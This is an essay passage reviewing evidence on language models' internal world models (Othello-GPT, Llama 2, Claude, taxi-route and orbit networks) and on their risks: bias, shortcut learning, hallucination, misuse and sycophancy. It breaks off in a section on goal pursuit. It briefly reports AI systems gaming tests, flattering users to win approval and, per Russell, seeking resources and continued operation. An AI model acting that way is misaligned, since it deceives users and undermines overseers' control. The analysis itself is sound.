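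They then looked for the board. Linear probes did badly, getting at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or so for an untrained network. A slightly more powerful probe, itself a tiny neural network, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, or about one square per board. On an untrained network the same kind of probe got about 26% wrong. (Even that is better than always answering "empty", which is wrong 47% of the time, because traces of the moves survive the random layers.)

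For the intervention, Li and colleagues picked a square and changed its disc in the network's activations, for example from white to black. If x stands for the activations, the edit was

x′ = x − α × (gradient of the probe's loss for the altered board)

This is the same kind of step that an optimizer takes in training, except that it adjusts the activations instead of the parameters. It has to be repeated several times, in one layer after another. The researchers then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board. If there were eight legal moves, they took the network's top eight and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

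In the same test on another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. I find this the most convincing part of the experiment, because the network can't have had stored answers for boards it could never reach through legal moves.

The linear probes failed because they were trained to label discs as black or white, whereas the model's activations linearly encode whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly, while those for black and white never got above 75%. The players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A linear probe for black would need the same pattern of activations to mean black on one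 turn and white on the next.

Editing the board also became easier. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, in the direction the probe had found for "mine", was enough to turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, with an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the direction for "empty" removed a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

The internal board doesn't explain everything Othello-GPT does, though. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. As the game board fills up, each remaining empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may also use a shortcut in the endgame.

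The result holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

By Bender and Koller's definition, Othello-GPT still hasn't learned what a disc is. But it learned to represent the state of the board from sequences of moves alone, and it used that representation to choose the next move. Othello is a very favourable case because the moves completely determine the board. Ordinary text describes a much larger world, often incompletely or wrongly.

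### Places and dates in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the world in a model trained on ordinary text. They gave Meta's Llama 2 the names of 39,585 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's activations. They did the same for the death years of 37,539 historical figures.

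The main measure was R², the share of the variation in the true values that a probe's predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. Probes on the largest Llama 2 model scored 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for places within New York City, many of which are obscure.

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves pointed out a weakness in this evidence. The model might represent only which country a place is in, and the probe might supply the geography by learning where each country lies. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out at a time. For each place in that country, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to the place's true location than it put the place itself. This share was about 7% when the country was included in training and 16% when it was left out, still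 far below the 50% expected by chance. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong spot, and Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence of a real map.

They also found single neurons that respond to location or date. In one test, they gave a smaller Llama 2 model the title and creator of a song, film or book, followed by "was written in 19", and held one "time neuron" at different values. This changed the decade the model predicted in all three examples.

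Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the probes again with word vectors as a further control. This older technique gives each word a single fixed list of numbers, computed from the words that tend to appear near it, and does not process sentences. The average of the vectors for the words in a place's name predicted its coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish between places with the same name, reached 0.79. The smallest Llama 2 model scored about 0.9 on the same places.

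The vectors reflect geography through differences in vocabulary, without using explicit coordinates. Names of places further east are closer to British spellings such as "organising", and names of places further west are closer to the names of American universities.

Barenholtz also calculated that always guessing the average position of the known places in the correct country would score 0.96, better than Llama 2. Within countries, Llama 2 ordered places only weakly, with correlations of about 0.36 for latitude and 0.24 for longitude. When Barenholtz left out a continent, every probe did worse than guessing the average.

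Llama 2 did locate places more precisely than the word vectors. Half of its estimates were within about 760 kilometres of the true location, compared with about 2,450 for the Wikipedia vectors. But the control makes the original scores much weaker evidence, since a high R² doesn't show that the network built a map as it processed the name. The comparison also confirms that ordinary text contains a good deal of geographic information that statistical methods can extract.

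The same objection doesn't work against Othello-GPT, because averaging fixed vectors throws away the order of the moves, and in Othello the order decides who holds a square. Barenholtz also says that the control has no bearing on results from interventions.

### A step inside Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic traced some of the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot, turns a prompt into an answer. They then intervened on those steps to test their account.

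One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model's activity represented Texas at an intermediate step before the answer, Austin. When they replaced that activity with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. This replacement corresponds to changing a disc on the Othello board. It shows that the model combined two facts, using the result of the first to find the second, rather than relying only on a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

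The model also planned ahead when it wrote rhyming verse. Before it began a line, representations of possible rhyming words for its end were already active, and the model wrote the line to end with one of those words. Training rewards a model only for predicting the next word, but choosing that word well can require representing a word that comes much later.

According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, the company's own summary of the work, the model adds by using one path through the network to estimate roughly how large the sum is and another to work out the last digit exactly. For 36 + 59, it combines an estimate in the low nineties with a final 5 to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the one, as people learn to do at school. That explanation came from what people write about addition and did not describe the model's own calculation.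 Ted Chiang had treated GPT-3's failure to carry as a sign that it lacked the rules of arithmetic, but a model can evidently add correctly by another method.

These are selected examples. The method traces only part of what happens inside the model, and it gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It can show that the model used an intermediate step to reach a particular answer, but not how often the model does this.

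### Valid routes and impossible streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues warned that a network can appear to have a world model when it doesn't. They used a simplified game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs deep, a program that keeps no record of the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time. Predicting legal moves is therefore a weak test of whether a network has a world model.

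Their main experiment used Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street in their data. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, generated routes as lists of compass directions, and trained networks to predict the next turn. Some networks saw only shortest routes, while others saw random walks through the streets. Nearly every turn the networks predicted was legal. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of points.

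A better test uses the fact that two routes to the same intersection, on the way to the same destination, leave the driver with exactly the same options. If L(s) is the set of legal ways to continue after route s, then

L(s₁) = L(s₂)

whenever s₁ and s₂ end at the same place. A network with a good map should treat the two routes alike. On this test, where 1 is perfect, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50.

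Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's routes implied, adding a false street only when no real one would fit. The map for the random-walk network still had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the same rate. That map looked much more like Manhattan, so the number of mistakes alone didn't explain why the network's map was so distorted.

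They then forced the networks to make detours by sometimes replacing the chosen turn with another legal one. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Turns replaced at random | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The network that found such good routes was almost useless once it was forced off them. Similarly, Othello-GPT did well on the new tests when trained on random games but badly when trained on championship games. Strong players and efficient drivers cover only a small part of the possible positions and routes, so their records contain less information about the rest.

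Large language models had trouble with a related test, in which Vafa and colleagues gave them puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to settle the arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about what could still be true, and it scored only 0.21 for consistency.

### A good map and a lost driver

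The random-walk network has since turned out to be better than its map suggested. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could identify 99.6% of the intersections from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy. They also changed the taxi's position in those activations to another intersection one turn from the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the network then chose the right turn for the new position. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it 8% of the time after an edit with a random intersection.

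A separate pattern of activations encodes the direction of the destination, somewhat like a compass. Removing it left the turns legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach.

Beckmann and colleagues traced most of the illegal turns behind the impossible map to the network losing track of the taxi's position. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections mostly within 244 dimensions, so their patterns overlap. If the pattern for the true position grows weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network makes a turn that would be legal there. The pattern for the true position was weakest when a taxi had driven a long way and still had far to go, which hardly ever happened in training. Rides in the training data typically started nine moves from the destination, while Vafa and colleagues had tested the network on trips with a median length of 32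 moves.

When the researchers strengthened the model's representation of the correct position after each move, the share of rides with no illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on a hard version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. Losing track of its position is therefore an important part of the model's problem, but probably not all of it, because more than a quarter of the rides in the detour test still failed.

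The defence doesn't extend to the networks trained on shortest routes. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of the intersections in one of them and 17% in another, and the streets were hard to recover too. The network that found routes best on ordinary trips therefore had one of the worst maps by this measure. But Vafa and colleagues' own probe had located the taxi 91% of the time in the first of these two networks, so the size of the weakness depends on how one measures it.

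Better training can help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains from using more layers, and proposes training a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. Beckmann and colleagues recovered 95% of the streets from a network trained this way on random walks, compared with 82% from a similar network trained only to predict turns.

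### Orbits without gravity

A map of streets is a record of what connects to what. Physics asks for something more compact, a law that applies everywhere. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits acquires Newton's law of gravity:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between a planet and its sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The network trained on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems and predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

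Vafa and colleagues then trained it a little further to output forces, on the reasoning that a network that had found the law should need few examples. Its forces were poor. They gave them to a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and it came back with a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't contain the distance at all. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

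That comparison somewhat favors the simple method. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so nobody could work out the force on it from the path alone. When Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula, they allowed for this by including two true forces from every test system in the extra training. Within each system, the network then only had to account for distance, and it still failed. I think this is good evidence that it predicted orbits without a general law of force, as an astronomer could with Kepler's ellipses. But its original training had not required it to separate force from motion.

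In a smaller test, three leading chatbots of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor, although all three models can state Newton's law. The numbers weren't labelled as forces in the prompt, so the models may have failed to recognise the problem rather than to understand the physics.

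The same paper returned to Othello and found that a network given further training to report the board often got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. The network also tended to confuse two different boards more when they allowed the same moves. This makes sense, because its original training rewarded it only for legal moves.

The Othello network had still learned more than a list of moves. With further training, it could identify which player had more discs with 96% accuracy, while a network of the same design without the Othello training reached 75%. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar mixture in the taxi network, which had a map but also a bias towards legal moves. It represented intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways. This grouping appeared early in training, before the network could distinguish individual intersections, and later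 made many of its mistakes harmless.

### Many small rules

A network could compute a correct internal board in more than one way. Researchers who examined Othello-GPT in 2024 found many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is sometimes wrong, but rules in later layers usually correct the error. It applies only to that part of the board, whereas a person would use the same rule about trapped discs everywhere.

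Researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics", though they couldn't rule out a single short procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) gives a similar account of how language models do arithmetic. Individual neurons boost certain kinds of answers, such as those within a range or with a particular pattern of digits, and their combined effect usually picks out the right number.

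The possibility that a network learns many local rules is the most serious alternative to the idea that prediction leads it to the short rule behind its data. A collection of local rules takes far more bits to write down than the rule about trapped discs, and it is more likely to fail in positions that rarely came up in training. The network's design may partly explain why it would learn local rules instead. A person follows a game by updating the board after each move, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers and can't carry out sixty updates in sequence. It has to reconstruct the board from the whole list of moves in a few steps, and the rule that seems simplest to a person may not be the simplest for the network.

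The rules of thumb explain how the network arrives at its representation of the board, and the interventions still show that later layers use that representation. Not every network consists only of such rules. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, represents the best moves for later turns and that, in some positions, its choice of the current move depends on them. Leela isn't a language model, but its network is of the same general type. Neel Nanda had also found, in earlier work, that a network doing addition modulo 113 used one trigonometric method for every sum.

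### How much of a world is enough?

The claim that a network trained only to predict symbols can hold nothing beyond surface statistics is false, and Othello-GPT is a clear counterexample. Its training data contained lists of moves but not the board, yet the trained network represents the board internally. An untrained network lacks this representation, and changing the representation changes the moves Othello-GPT predicts. Calling the board a statistical pattern in lists of moves doesn't rescue the claim, because "statistics" would then include the state of the game and would no longer limit what the network can learn.

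The evidence for large language models is thinner. Claude's step through Texas shows that such a model can represent something the prompt doesn't mention and use it to reach an answer. This doesn't show that the model has a single, consistent picture of the world, and GPT-4's inconsistency about the seating puzzles is evidence that it didn't have one even for three chairs. Beckmann and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Michael Lepori and others that language models sometimes build a representation from a prompt and then fail to use it.

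These representations also don't have to resemble a person's. Othello-GPT represents the pieces on the board as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white, and Claude adds without carrying. Such differences may be harmless, but they make it risky to assume that a model that succeeds at one task will succeed at another that a person would find just as easy. The taxi network trained on shortest routes went from 99% valid routes to 8% when somebody changed one turn in ten, and this weakness was not apparent from its performance on ordinary trips.

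## What did the argument get right about risk?

Few of the people who called machine learning mere statistics thought it was harmless. Many of them wanted the public to worry about different risks. In a talk published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski said that the pressing ethical questions in machine learning were about "how people can exploit other people" and how careless people could build immoral behaviour into automated systems, rather than about machines taking over the world. He compared the industry to atomic scientists who worried so much about setting fire to the atmosphere that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons.

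Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, wrote in Communications of the ACM around 2017 that the most menacing risk in AI was "stuff that does not work". The GDELT Project's *Does AI Truly Learn* argues that the word "learning" is itself a risk, because people who think of code and statistics as a learner lose track of the software's limits at a time when hospitals and carmakers are starting to rely on it.

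The critics warned about biased data, failure in unfamiliar conditions, misplaced trust in fluent text, misuse and lost jobs. Some of these dangers follow from the view that a model reproduces patterns in its data, so they are evidence for the view if they happened. Others would be just as likely if the view were false.

### Prejudice in the records

Bias is the risk that follows most directly from the argument. In Idle Words' *The Moral Economy of Tech* (2016), Cegłowski called machine learning "money laundering for bias". The records of past decisions that go in contain people's prejudices, but the number that comes out looks impartial and has no author to blame. In a 2019 remark that Willison (2019) quotes, he added that lenders could use this deliberately to get around rules against discrimination.

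In *Past Performance is Not Indicative of Future Results* (November 2020), the novelist Cory Doctorow wrote that police may find more crime in Black neighbourhoods because they stop and search more people there. Suppose that two neighbourhoods have equal amounts of crime, but the police have always sent 60% of their patrols to one and 40% to the other. If officers record only the crimes they come across, the records will show a 60–40 split. A model that fits the records perfectly will recommend the same patrols again. Next year's records will then seem to confirm the recommendation, so more data of the same kind won't help.

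A classifier can also exaggerate a pattern in its training data, because it usually outputs only the most likely answer. In 2017 Jieyu Zhao and colleagues trained a network to identify the activity in a photograph and who was doing it. Women were the cooks in 67% of the training photographs of cooking, and in 84% of the network's answers.

Such patterns remain even when text is collected from the whole web. Bender and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI found GPT-2's training pages by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were under 30. The developers of another collection removed any page containing a word from a list of about 400, most of them related to sex. This filter also removes text from sites that gay and transgender people built for themselves.

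*Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) goes further and argues that today's language models can't avoid harmful bias, because it comes directly from their design. Developers have made chatbots more polite, but Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, whose work the paper cites, found in 2024 that prejudice can remain where nobody is looking for it. They asked language models to sentence an imaginary murderer based on a statement by the defendant. The models chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases when the statement was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard American English. When asked directly about Black people, the newer models were mostly complimentary.

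### Welfare, hiring and arrests

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to flag childcare benefit claims that might be wrong. The model was trained on past claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and its inputs included whether the claimant was a Dutch citizen. The officials who checked the flagged claims received no explanation of why the model had flagged them. In those years the authority ordered tens of thousands of parents to repay benefits, often tens of thousands of euros each. Not all of these cases began with the model, and much of the damage came from a law that turned small mistakes into huge debts. The Dutch data protection regulator ruled that the authority's use of nationality was discriminatory, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

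Amsterdam then tried to build a fair model for checking welfare applications. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw described the attempt in June 2025. The model used 15 characteristics and left out nationality, gender and age, but its first version still wrongly flagged foreign citizens more often than Dutch ones. The developers narrowed the gap by reweighting cases in the training data. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often instead. It was also no better at finding problems than the city's caseworkers, and Amsterdam abandoned it. Here Cegłowski's warning and Meyer's both came true, though the city was looking for bias and caught it before the model had done much harm.

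Amazon built the best-known hiring tool but said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. Reuters reported in October 2018 that the company had trained the program on ten years of job applications, most of them from men, to give applicants one to five stars. The program marked people down for the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and for having attended either of two women's colleges. Engineers removed those penalties but couldn't be sure the program wouldn't learn others, and Amazon disbanded the team.

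Software that screens job applicants is now common, and courts are starting to examine it. Derek Mobley says more than 100 employers turned him down through Workday's software, which he alleges discriminates against older applicants, among others. Workday denies discriminating. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed other applicants over 40 to join his claim.

Face recognition has led police to jail innocent people. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman in Manhattan. Software had listed him as a possible match for a blurry security camera image, and the woman then picked him out from a set of photographs. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and phone data placed him in Brooklyn at the time. He spent more than two days in custody before prosecutors dropped the case that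 July. By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight other wrongful arrests in the United States. It also found 15 police departments that had arrested people based on a match, without independent evidence.

A match is weak evidence because the software searches so many faces. If it wrongly matches one face in 100,000 and searches a million photographs, it will find about ten innocent people who look like the suspect. A witness who then picks one of them adds little evidence, since the software selected them for their resemblance.

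The errors also depend on the training data. In 2019 the American standards institute NIST tested 189 face recognition programs and found that many were 10 to 100 times as likely to confuse two Asian or two African American faces as two white ones. Some programs from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, presumably because they were trained on more Asian faces.

### X-rays from another hospital

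A model that learns whatever pattern fits its data may learn one that holds only in that data. John Zech and colleagues tested this in 2018 with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained networks to detect pneumonia using X-rays from one or two of the systems, then compared the networks' performance on new X-rays from the same source with their performance on X-rays from elsewhere.

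A network's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1. A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions. On X-rays from Indiana University, it scored 0.815.

Part of the reason was that 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Guessing "pneumonia" for every Mount Sinai X-ray would score 0.861 on the combined collection without examining the lungs at all. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, it was right more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right, but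 such clues are useless for detecting pneumonia at a third hospital.

Performance fell significantly in three of the five comparisons that Zech and colleagues made, so a network doesn't always fail on unfamiliar data. Chinchilla also compressed photographs well after training on text. But a good score on held-out data from the same source doesn't rule out the problem, because the shortcut works there too. Vision programs had similar trouble with unfamiliar scenes. Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (2018) quotes an account of a study in which adding a small elephant to a picture of a living room made programs misidentify other objects in the room.

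The X-ray networks did what their training rewarded, which wasn't quite what the researchers wanted. Meyer's column relayed a more troubling example. Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests, and somebody had pointed out that a learning algorithm could have found the same trick without anyone intending it, because cheating led to better results. Meyer was also ready to sign a petition against autonomous weapons, but was astonished that its list of dangers left out programmers' mistakes and misread data. David Parnas, who had publicly left the American missile-defence programme in the 1980s because he thought its goals were impossible, gave a similar warning about untrustworthy programs in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Communications of the ACM.

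These examples count against claim (d), that a narrow system won't do anything dangerous by itself, since a program with no will of its own can do serious damage if somebody relies on it.

### Fluent answers and confident guesses

The parrots paper's main warning about readers was that they take fluent text to be meaningful and reliable. Even a hostile reply, *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), accepted that people who don't know a model's limits can easily mistake coherence for truth. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a later critical essay, calls many of the paper's points about dangers important and defensible, but notes that it was the phrase in the title that spread.

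Bender and colleagues described a 2017 case in which Facebook's translation program turned a Palestinian man's Arabic post, "good morning", into "attack them" in Hebrew. Israeli police arrested him. The Hebrew was fluent, so nothing in it showed that the translation was wrong, whereas clumsy Hebrew might have made the police suspicious.

Meyer had tested Google Translate with the Russian sentence "Alekseia liubit Natasha", which means that Natasha loves Alex. Russian word endings show who loves whom, but the program relied on word order, as in English, and reversed the meaning. In Idle Words' *Deep-Fried Data* (2016), Cegłowski noticed that the same program turned Arabic news about the war in Syria into natural English but made a child's letter from summer camp sound like Frankenstein's monster. He blamed its training texts. Today's chatbots translate Meyer's sentence correctly, so reliance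 on word order was a fault of that program, not of statistical translation in general.

Doctorow made the stronger claim that machine learning has no theory of what causes what, and so "can't know when it's making a mistake". If that were strictly true, a language model could not predict which questions it would answer correctly.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions in areas such as law, health and software. It takes every question that a model fails to answer correctly and counts how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or an admission that it didn't know:

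guessing rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + declined)

The guessing rate, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. A model that gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 200 wrong and declines 200 has a guessing rate of 50%, though only 20% of its responses were false. The figures below come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and the firm's other reports from October and November 2026.

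| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |

A model could get a low guessing rate by declining every question, so the firm's net score also matters. It is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest, at 54. Combined with its guessing rate, this implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and fewer than 5% wrong, so more than nine in ten of its full answers were right. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48, with about 65% right and 17% wrong. Claude answered more questions correctly, but Gemini was much better at declining those it would have got wrong. Doctorow's claim is therefore false, at least for questions of this kind.

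The improvement is recent. When Artificial Analysis first published the test, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, but it guessed on 88% of the questions it couldn't answer. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that this rate fell by 38 percentage points in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut its rate from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra isn't strictly comparable with that 51%, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

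All these models trained by predicting the next word, so that can't be why some guess fifteen times as often as others. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that the way developers mark answers is partly to blame. Suppose that a model's best guess has a probability p of being right. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess gains p points on average, so guessing always pays. If a wrong answer costs a point, the average gain is

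p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

and guessing pays only when p is above one half. Most tests have used the first kind of marking, and developers choose models that do well on tests.

The critics were therefore right that language models tend to produce plausible falsehoods, and the higher figures in the table are a serious problem for anyone who uses those models to look things up. They were wrong if they thought the problem could not be reduced. Meyer himself has moved towards the view that something can be done. In a 2023 column quoted in *Worth Reading* (2023), he compared an AI programming assistant to a cocky graduate student, widely read and polite but "thoroughly, invariably, sloppy and unreliable". *AI for software engineering* (Meyer, 2025) still calls hallucination one of two overwhelming obstacles to programming with AI, but proposes combining the models' creativity with formal proof. OpenAI's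 computer-checked proofs of October 2026 are an example of this combination in mathematics.

### Misuse, surveillance and jobs

Yoshua Bengio told Knight that misuse and lost jobs worried him more than a machine takeover. He wanted society to agree on a response and "not leave it to the law of the jungle". *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) later listed harms from automation alongside discrimination and misinformation.

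These dangers don't follow from the view that models only reproduce patterns. Forgers and propagandists need a tool that works, and employers have little reason to replace people with one that doesn't. Bender and colleagues cited a demonstration by Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse that GPT-3 could write posts in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, which extremists could use to make a message board look busy. GPT-3 could write these posts without understanding them, but only because it was good at imitation.

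Criminals have misused machine learning to commit fraud. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent them about $25 million after a video call in which the company's finance chief and other colleagues were all computer-generated fakes.

The evidence on jobs is less clear. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in August 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in the first two years. If AI caused the American decline, that decline supports Bengio's worry and is evidence against the view that the technology would stay too limited to matter.

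Cegłowski did derive the risk of surveillance from how the systems work. If a program's abilities come from training a fairly simple network on huge amounts of data, companies have a reason to collect all the data they can. He expected microphones in people's homes, and worried most about a democratic government using the collected records against an unpopular minority. Clearview AI later built a face recognition service for the police from more than 30 billion photographs, most of them taken from the web without permission. The Dutch regulator fined it 30.5 million euros in 2024.

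### Harms that grew because the systems improved

Several of these harms are large only because the systems became good enough for people to use and trust. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), said that better text would advance both helpful and harmful uses. Many of the critics did not expect the systems to become so useful. Bender (2023) told doctors at a Toronto children's hospital that language models had "almost no appropriate use cases". If everyone had agreed with her, very few people would have used the models or been harmed by their mistakes.

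A more accurate tool can leave its user with more undetected errors. Suppose a program gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, and its user checks them all and catches nine errors in ten. The user misses two errors. If a later version gets only five in 100 wrong, the user may come to trust it and check only one answer in ten. The user now misses between four and five errors in every 100 answers, and probably asks the program many more questions.

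People confided in ELIZA in the 1960s, so a program doesn't need much ability to win someone's trust. But ELIZA had few users and could not give anyone medical advice. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs that they might be planning suicide. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that was more than a million people.

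The attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), the states say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

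If the allegations are true, they fit the parrots paper's warning about trusting fluent text. But patterns in web text may be only part of the cause. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and said that training on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed. A model trained on approval can tell a distressed person what they want to hear, even if its original training text contained plenty of better advice.

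## Was it right that such systems could not act on their own?

The Dutch tax authority's model only flagged claims, and officials demanded the repayments. The face recognition software only listed possible matches, and police officers made the arrests. These cases don't test claim (d), that a machine learning system won't do anything dangerous by itself, because in both of them people acted on the program's output.

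The case for the claim is that a trained network is a function. It turns an input into an output and then does nothing until it receives another input. It has no wishes, and whether its output affects anything depends on what people have connected to it. If harm follows, somebody must have asked for it, connected the network to the wrong equipment or trusted a bad answer, and the remedy is to deal with that person.

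The computer scientist Jaron Lanier defended a version of this in *The Myth Of AI* (November 2014). He imagined cheap 3D-printed drones that can find and kill people, which terrorists, disaffected teenagers or a computer program might send out. Lanier argued that it makes little difference who or what sends them, because the danger comes from the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. With enough drones, even a random process could cause the harm. He thought talk of autonomous algorithms let people avoid the harder political problem of how to stop anyone from doing harm with such devices.

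This argument works for a killer drone because almost anything the drone does is harmful. It works less well for general-purpose equipment, where the harm depends mostly on how well the commands are chosen. A random process typing commands into a computer would produce little except error messages, while a skilled thief could empty a bank account through the same internet connection. Lanier also said that no algorithm was yet good enough to run the drones, so part of his reassurance depended on the state of algorithms in 2014.

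### Pursuing a goal without wanting anything

The argument that a system has no wishes, so any harm must come from a person, assumes that only something with wishes can pursue a goal. Gutierrez took this for granted when he asked how code could become self-aware. In his article for insideBIGDATA, he treated the matter as settled by Andrew Ng's remark that most people Ng had talked to didn't think the field was on a path to sentience and consciousness.

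But Brooks's chess programs, though they had no wish to win, still pursued a win in the sense that they picked the moves that made it more likely. Their lack of understanding did not make a human opponent any less likely to lose.

Stuart Russell made this point in a reply to Lanier and others on Edge in 2014. He wrote that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". Quality here has a technical meaning. A designer gives every possible outcome a score U, called its utility, and the machine chooses

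the action a that maximises the average of U(outcome of a)

where the average allows for uncertainty about what the action will lead to. Russell saw two problems with this. The scores may not match what people value, which is very hard to write down. And almost any task is easier for a machine that keeps running and has plenty of computing power and other resources, so a sufficiently capable one will try to secure those things, without any instinct for survival.

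He added that a system told to optimise some variables will often push the others to extremes. Suppose a program divides 100 hours of work between production, x, and safety checks, y. The designer has told it to maximise x but wants something more like x × y, because production without any safety checks is worthless.

| Program | Production x | Safety checks y | Value to the designer, x × y |
|---|---|---|---|
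| Poor at its task | 60 | 40 | 2,400 |
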